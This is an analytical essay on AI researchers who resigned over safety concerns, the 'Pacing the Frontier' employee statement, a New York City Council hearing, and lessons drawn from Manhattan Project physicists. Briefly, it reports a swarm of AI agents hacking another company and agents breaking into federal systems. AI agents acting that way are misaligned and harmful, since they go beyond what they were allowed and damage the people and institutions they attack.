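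Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received an evaluation. At the end of April the press reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. More than 600 employees had signed a last letter asking Pichai to refuse.

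Turner said in his announcement of the essay that he resigned because Google DeepMind had broken its founding promise by selling AI to the military without restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He could have joined a competitor, which he thinks usually brings a large bonus, but he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote the essay.

His campaign had one independently reported effect. In March the *New York Times* wrote that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested, and the legal brief made them worry that it might back out again. Their reluctance may have delayed the deal by some weeks. The people responsible for that reluctance were still working at Google, or had been in 2018. Turner resigned after the deal was signed, so his resignation couldn't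 have contributed.

The protests of 2018 also led Google to adopt principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both prohibitions in February 2025. Employees who stayed had won a restriction on their company's work that lasted more than six years, but they could not keep it once management changed its mind.

Some of Turner's account can't be checked because he doesn't quote private conversations without permission, and he warns readers to weigh his descriptions accordingly. He is guessing that Dean could have stopped the deal and that Dean never threatened to leave. He reasons that a threat to leave would have produced at least one binding restriction. But he concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that Elon Musk's company xAI would have supplied its AI anyway, so at best Dean could have kept Google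 out.

Dean left Google in August, several weeks after the essay appeared. Turner then added a note saying that Dean had honoured his pledge, but admitted that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that Dean left after 27 years to start a company that will automate scientific research, with three long-standing colleagues. This is a sufficient explanation, and it would be wrong to count Dean among those who resigned on principle.

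None of the researchers who left later seems to have resigned because an earlier one did. Turner writes admiringly that Hinton gave up his job to speak freely, but Turner's own reasons were the deaths in January and the Pentagon deal. Coxon objected to the race between the companies. Earlier departures may have made it easier to imagine leaving, which Robert Wilson said he had not been able to do at Los Alamos, but this effect would be very hard to measure.

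### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

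The signatories of the open letter asked for help in building the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, so someone who wanted to continue at full speed for the time being could have signed it. Many accounts exaggerate this request. NDTV, in a syndicated commentary, calls it an open letter for a slowdown, and Scripps News writes that the signatories wanted to rein in Big Tech. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) is more accurate.

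OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and signing didn't require much courage once the employers approved. Still, nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day. They apparently didn't want their colleagues or future employers to know they had agreed with a mild request. A few days later, the total had risen to 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

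The signatories' seniority mattered more than their number. They included Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start the company Safe Superintelligence. An official who knew nothing about AI could see from the list that worry about its speed extended beyond a few disaffected engineers, which no resignation could have shown. But the administration they petitioned was passive about regulating AI, and they gave up nothing that would have forced it to respond.

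### Attention and policy

Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Musk all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives this sequence but doesn't claim that the resignation caused the statements. Coxon may have made it harder for the executives to stay silent, but OpenAI had already paused its most advanced training that summer, after a swarm of its agents hacked another company. The title of Amodei's essay on the subject, "We Must Pace the Frontier", also sounds much more like the employees' statement than like Coxon's thread.

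The most tangible result of the departures is that public bodies now ask those who left to testify. On 5 October 2026, Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo appeared before the New York City Council. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon told the councillors he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, which could end in human extinction. Kokotajlo asked the companies to be more open and to slow down developing their leading models.

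Turner's resignation helped him gain access to the Council, but his best-known contribution there was unrelated to the contract he had resigned over. When Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked how to balance safety against competition with China, he answered that misaligned AI was "everyone's adversary", including America's, and might one day be more powerful than China.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent representatives only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Musk's company did not appear even after a subpoena. Menin asked the four companies that attended to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none could. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that companies should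 not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of it. The answer annoyed Menin, but critics can now hold OpenAI to it because Dwyer gave it under oath.

The researchers who left deserve only part of the credit for the hearing. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that Menin said the world had learned of AI's potential dangers because of whistleblowers. But Chen also connects the hearing with a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of federal agencies. Those incidents would have given councillors enough reason to hold a hearing even if Coxon had kept his job.

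The Council was considering ten bills, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. One would let people sue AI companies directly, and another would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines when a company breaks the law. The second could help people who leave in the future a lot, since Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth to speak. But it would not have paid Coxon, because he didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a law. All ten bills were still proposals at the time of the hearing, and a city has limited power over companies that operate worldwide.

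The federal government could do far more, but it has done little that the researchers who left would want. President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax". In late September he signed an agreement with leading companies that sets out voluntary steps and largely leaves them to police themselves. The companies' own alarm probably did more to bring about the agreement than anyone's resignation.

Polls don't help settle what the departures achieved. NDTV's commentary says two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but one figure can't show whether they came to that view after Coxon's thread or had held it for years. To measure his effect, pollsters would have had to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after he resigned, and even then the hacking incidents would have made the result hard to interpret.

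### The case for staying

A researcher who is worried about AI can reasonably argue for keeping his job. The NDTV commentary, which mostly sympathises with the people who left, compares the problem to building a spacecraft, whose safety can be studied from the ground but not fully tested without going into space. Much alignment research similarly requires access to the newest models, which only a few companies have. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic makes sense on this view, since he kept that access when he changed employers.

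This is a good argument for people like Hubinger, but it would have been a poor one for Coxon, who worried that models were becoming capable too quickly. Pretraining makes models more capable, so if he was right about the danger, he was contributing to it. A safety researcher's position is also less clear than it looks, because a company can use good safety work to justify releasing a model sooner.

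The second argument is that somebody less careful will take the empty post. NDTV's commentator writes that companies will replace the staff who quit, which is probably true of most who leave. Scripps News calls Coxon relatively junior, and Turner described himself as one of hundreds of research scientists. Turner reckoned that his departure could not have hurt Google, so he went to Dean first.

A company can easily replace someone who does routine work, but it may struggle to replace one of the few people who know how to do a particular job. The nuclear record suggests that nobody can be sure in advance who those people are. The replacement won't necessarily be less careful than the person who left. If most applicants share the leaver's fears, the next person may be just as worried and still willing to do the work.

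Companies use the same reasoning about each other. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe they must build superintelligence first because nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble". Each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but if they all accept the argument, the race continues even though most of the people in it would prefer to slow down. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" tried to solve this problem by asking for a way to slow down together, which was a better answer to it than leaving one by one.

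The third argument is about influence. Hassabis tried and failed to give DeepMind a governance structure partly independent of Google. In a book that Turner quotes, he said he then decided to build trust with Google's leaders, because someone "at the table" can help decide a safety issue when it comes up. Turner replied, "What steering?" Hassabis had been at the table throughout the Pentagon negotiations, and the contract still contained no binding restriction. Turner thought that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a governance board, and also has company shares and friendships to protect.

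On the Pentagon contract he seems to be right, but Turner himself mentions a case that points the other way. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry was among the successful ones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Somebody inside the company had apparently stopped a weapons project without resigning or going public. Companies don't announce such successes, so outsiders probably underestimate what people who stay can achieve.

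Turner also argues that people who stay after their company crosses a limit they declared make all their later promises less credible. If a scientist has pledged never to support autonomous weapons and keeps working after his employer sells unrestricted AI to an army that wants such weapons, officials will conclude that he won't act on his next pledge either. Turner thinks such a scientist should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit that he no longer holds it, or quit. This is fair to people who signed a pledge, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who never made one or who thinks the contract doesn't cross the line.

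Researchers also don't always have to leave in order to speak. Hinton thought he couldn't talk freely about AI while he worked for Google, and in 2024 OpenAI's contracts restrained people even after they had left. But Hubinger said publicly that his employer, Anthropic, had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and when CNN asked the company for comment, it referred CNN to his follow-up post. That post pointed to Anthropic's published risk report, which acknowledges the concern but says that present models have little chance of gaining such power. Hubinger could be blunt about a future danger because his company had already admitted it. The company might be much less tolerant if it were hiding a present danger and an employee wanted to reveal it.

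## How far does the nuclear comparison apply to AI researchers?

The nuclear comparison helps explain why AI researchers join companies whose work they think is dangerous, but it is less useful for understanding what happens when they leave. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and many AI researchers now give much the same reason about a rival company or China. But AI researchers who leave can give their reasons the same day and have other employers to choose from, and the rivals they feared are usually still there.

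### Lessons people have drawn from the bomb

By 2023 some AI researchers treated histories of the Manhattan Project as required reading, according to Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023). Katja Grace had already studied Leo Szilard to find out whether someone who foresees a dangerous technology can make it safer. MIRI, an AI safety institute, summarised her findings in *New report* (2015). Szilard's secret 1934 patent on the nuclear chain reaction achieved nothing. He had more success persuading physicists not to publish sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published his measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. Several countries then started weapons programmes.

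Szilard's secrecy may have hindered a bomb programme more than any physicist's refusal to work on one. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Szilard got Enrico Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite badly and came to depend on heavy water, which was hard to get and easy to sabotage. Fermi's paper might not have helped them, though, because they seem to have missed the accurate figures that Soviet physicists published.

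Ord also lists people who seem to have had a dramatic effect on the bomb, in some cases changing its timing by a year or more. They include managers, spies, politicians and the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, who flew to America to ask why officials were ignoring a British report on the bomb. Nobody is on the list for refusing to take part. Ord admits that the list favours people whose actions were easy to observe, and quiet refusals are hard to observe.

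The historian Alex Wellerstein gives individuals less credit. He says in Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that serious historians emphasise the institutions that built the bomb, and that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt probably made little difference to when it was ready. The letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments. The push to build a bomb came from a British report, which reached the right people in 1941.

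In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, warns AI researchers by describing two American races against opponents that weren't racing. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but a new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield fears that AI researchers will one day call for a crash programme because they wrongly believe that China has one, and he compares such a call to Einstein's letter. If Wellerstein is right, the letter is a bad example. But the British physicists whose work did start the race also feared a German bomb, so Belfield's warning still holds.

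Readers made two good objections. One reader accused Belfield of hindsight, because in 1939 a German bomb was a real possibility and would have been a disaster. Ord agrees that racing Germany was reasonable, and points out that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than America spent on the bomb. Another reader complained that Belfield had drawn his lessons from two cases that suited his argument. America also made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviet Union to take ten years to build a bomb when it took four. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not claimed that mistaken races were the more common error.

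Common Dreams recently argued that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence, and with it a profound responsibility. That is true of the physicists as a group, but much less true of each of them individually, as Rotblat's departure showed.

### What historians object to

Martin and Halina rejected the comparison in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019). They argued that physicists understood the nucleus before starting on the bomb, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. The Trinity test also showed everyone that the bomb worked, but researchers can't agree on how they would recognise a machine with general intelligence.

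They were answering people who wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, so these points concern whether such a project would succeed much more than whether anyone should work on it. Some of their other points are now out of date. They wrote that people worried less about AI than they had about Hitler, but some people who build AI, such as Evan Hubinger, now say openly that it could kill everyone. They also thought no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's cost, about $30 billion in today's money. Investors have since valued Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion.

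Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have little say in how the government uses what they build, as was true of the nuclear physicists. This is the one similarity they accept, and it is the most important one for a researcher who is thinking of leaving.

### One project and many companies

A physicist who left the Manhattan Project had no competing Western bomb project to join, but AI researchers have many possible employers. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments.

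A researcher who wants to change what his employer does is in a stronger position than a physicist at Los Alamos was, because AI companies compete for staff and losing a few important people can hurt one of them badly. The wartime army had no competitor to lose its physicists to. But a researcher who wants to slow AI down by leaving is in a weaker position than the physicist was, because people who leave one AI company often do the same work at another, as Jan Leike did, and the field then loses nothing.

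Moving to a competitor also makes it harder to persuade people that the whole industry is reckless. According to *‘They’re playing with our lives’* in The Straits Times, Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered Anthropic more cautious, and later left the industry. His second resignation was much better evidence than his first that he distrusted both companies.

Because companies do most of the work of building AI, researchers can ask the American government to restrain all of them at once, although the government also buys AI. In 1945, by contrast, the Franck group had to petition the same government that was building the bomb. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the country has a federal regulator. If such a bill passed, it would slow AI development far more than resignations would.

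Secrecy is also much weaker now. ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* compares AI insiders who raised the alarm with atomic scientists whose dissent was stifled by wartime secrecy. The two groups gave similar warnings but faced very different penalties for speaking. According to the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, Rotblat kept his reasons to himself under threat of deportation. AI researchers under confidentiality agreements mostly risk money or a lawsuit, and they can usually say in general terms why they are leaving. The public is far more likely to notice their departure, and colleagues who agree with them can leave too. They still can't publish the technical details that might prove them right, so people often have to take their word for it.

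This advantage could disappear. If a government took over the most advanced AI work and classified it, a researcher who left would be in much the same position as Rotblat.

### Why a warning about AI is harder to believe

When Lise Meitner refused to work on the atomic bomb, she did not have to explain what was wrong with it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) that a bomb can only destroy, whereas AI can help with almost any goal. Klyman and Piliero add that a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that the harmful use can't simply be switched off. Many decent people consider training such a system useful work, so a researcher's refusal to do it is harder to understand, and the employer has more replacements to choose from.

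The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and military use was, and that governments settled it by negotiation. Klyman and Piliero, by contrast, think nuclear technology has hard lines between the two. If Röhrlich is right, people could negotiate lines for AI too. A researcher who refuses only to work on autonomous weapons already has a line that the public can understand.

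Warnings about AI are also harder to check. Several physicists worked out on paper roughly how much uranium a bomb would need and how powerful it would be. Barak says nobody can predict the abilities of future AI systems this way, and he distrusts polls of experts that put a percentage on the danger. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, everyone could see what the atomic scientists had been worried about, but AI has caused no comparable disaster.

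Even a disaster may prompt only a limited response. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, world leaders took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority, and Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the bombings convinced them to stop the spread of the bomb. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research on the bomb's history, describes President Truman as only half persuaded that nuclear weapons called for extraordinary measures.

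Money can make a researcher who leaves more believable. Scientists at Los Alamos had no shares in their work, but Anthropic's founders and employees together held $433 billion at the end of the company's first day on the stock market, according to Common Dreams. A researcher who resigns before their shares vest may be giving up a fortune, which newspapers will probably mention, though one who waits until they can sell gives up much less. A researcher who leaves but keeps their shares has a financial interest in the company they are warning the public about, which should also count in their favour. Those who stay are less believable because their shares give them a strong reason to think the work is safe enough.

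### Rivals that exist

Germany was no longer in the race for the bomb when Rotblat left Los Alamos, so he did not have to worry that it would overtake the Allies. AI researchers can see that their employers' competitors are still in the race, because those companies sell their products openly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, saying that if it paused alone, less cautious companies would dominate the industry.

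Barak argues more generally that a new technology becomes cheaper to build every year, so something nearly impossible at first eventually becomes inevitable. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. He expects a pause in AI to have a similar result. If he is right, a researcher who leaves can at best delay AI, and colleagues who stay have a respectable reason for doing so.

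The argument that "someone will build it anyway" doesn't settle whether to build it now, because a delay could still be worthwhile. Belfield wonders what would have happened if nobody had built the bomb until after Stalin died in 1953, when international control might have had a better chance, though nobody can test this.

The argument about rivals is also persuasive for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* quotes the magazine's October 1945 remark that fears of a possible enemy were "politically more potent than the more distant fear of atomic destruction". A researcher who finds the argument convincing should therefore check it with particular care.

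### A reason for joining that expires

Suppose a researcher called Anna joins Company A because she thinks Company B is reckless and might build superintelligence first. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent if B is alone and can take its time. If A competes, each company has an even chance of winning, but both have to hurry, and she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent if A wins and 25 per cent if B wins. The average is 17.5 per cent, which is lower than 20, so she is glad that A is competing and goes to help it. Her own work changes the odds only slightly, but she thinks it improves them.

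In 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Anna will probably never hear that about B, but her reason for working at A can stop holding even if B carries on. Suppose she finds out that A is less careful than she thought, and raises her estimate of the risk if A wins from 10 to 18 per cent. The average risk is now 21.5 per cent, and it would be better if A had stayed out. That becomes true once her estimate for A passes 15 per cent. At 15 per cent A would still be much safer than B, so it isn't enough for A's managers to say that they are more careful than their competitors. They also have to be careful enough to make up for the hurry they cause.

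For Anna, then, the equivalent of the news about Germany is more likely to be news about her own employer, such as that it has dropped a promise to stop, overruled its safety staff, or released a model that failed the company's own tests. Someone who had joined Anthropic because of its promise to stop had to decide whether to stay when the company dropped that promise in February 2026, though he might have accepted the company's explanation.

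Anna could also lose her reason for staying if she learned that B had fallen far behind or had agreed to a slowdown that outsiders could verify. Belfield suggests looking at where a rival's computing power is, how it is being used, how much governments are spending, and whether leading researchers have stopped publishing. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to track, because advanced chips are physical objects that few countries can make. If A were two years ahead, it could slow down without losing its lead. If Anna learned that A had such a lead and it still didn't slow down, she would know that fear of B was not its main motive.

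She should be wary of claims that B is about to win, because the people making them may want her to stay, and the evidence may be secret. The 1961 estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above Top Secret, so few people could learn that the danger had been imaginary. But she also shouldn't take B's silence as proof that it has stopped, because it may be working in secret.

Before she starts, Anna should write down what would make her leave. After two years at A she will have friends, shares and unfinished experiments there, and she will easily find new reasons to stay. This is roughly what happened at Los Alamos, where people who had come because of Germany stayed for other reasons. One of Belfield's readers called this a second danger of mistaken races, because people who have invested in a project seldom abandon it when they learn there is no race. Belfield agreed that stopping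 is probably harder than not starting. Rotblat had worked out his reason in 1939, before he asked to start work on the bomb, so he knew what the news about Germany meant for him.

Anna's note should name the rival. "Somebody else might get there first" can always justify staying, because if Company B gives up there will be Company C, and after that China. Anna may decide that competing with China is a good reason to stay, but she should have to make that decision rather than find one day that she is racing someone else.

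The note could list some events that would make her leave and others that would make her seriously consider it. She should give a dated copy to a friend outside the company. If she later resigns, she can show that she didn't invent her reason afterwards, which Rotblat could not do in 1985. Several colleagues who had written down the same condition could also leave together when it was met, and they would be harder to replace than one person.

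Anna may have chosen the wrong conditions, since nobody can foresee everything in such a fast-moving field. If one of them is met and she still wants to stay, she should at least have to explain why to the friend who has the copy.
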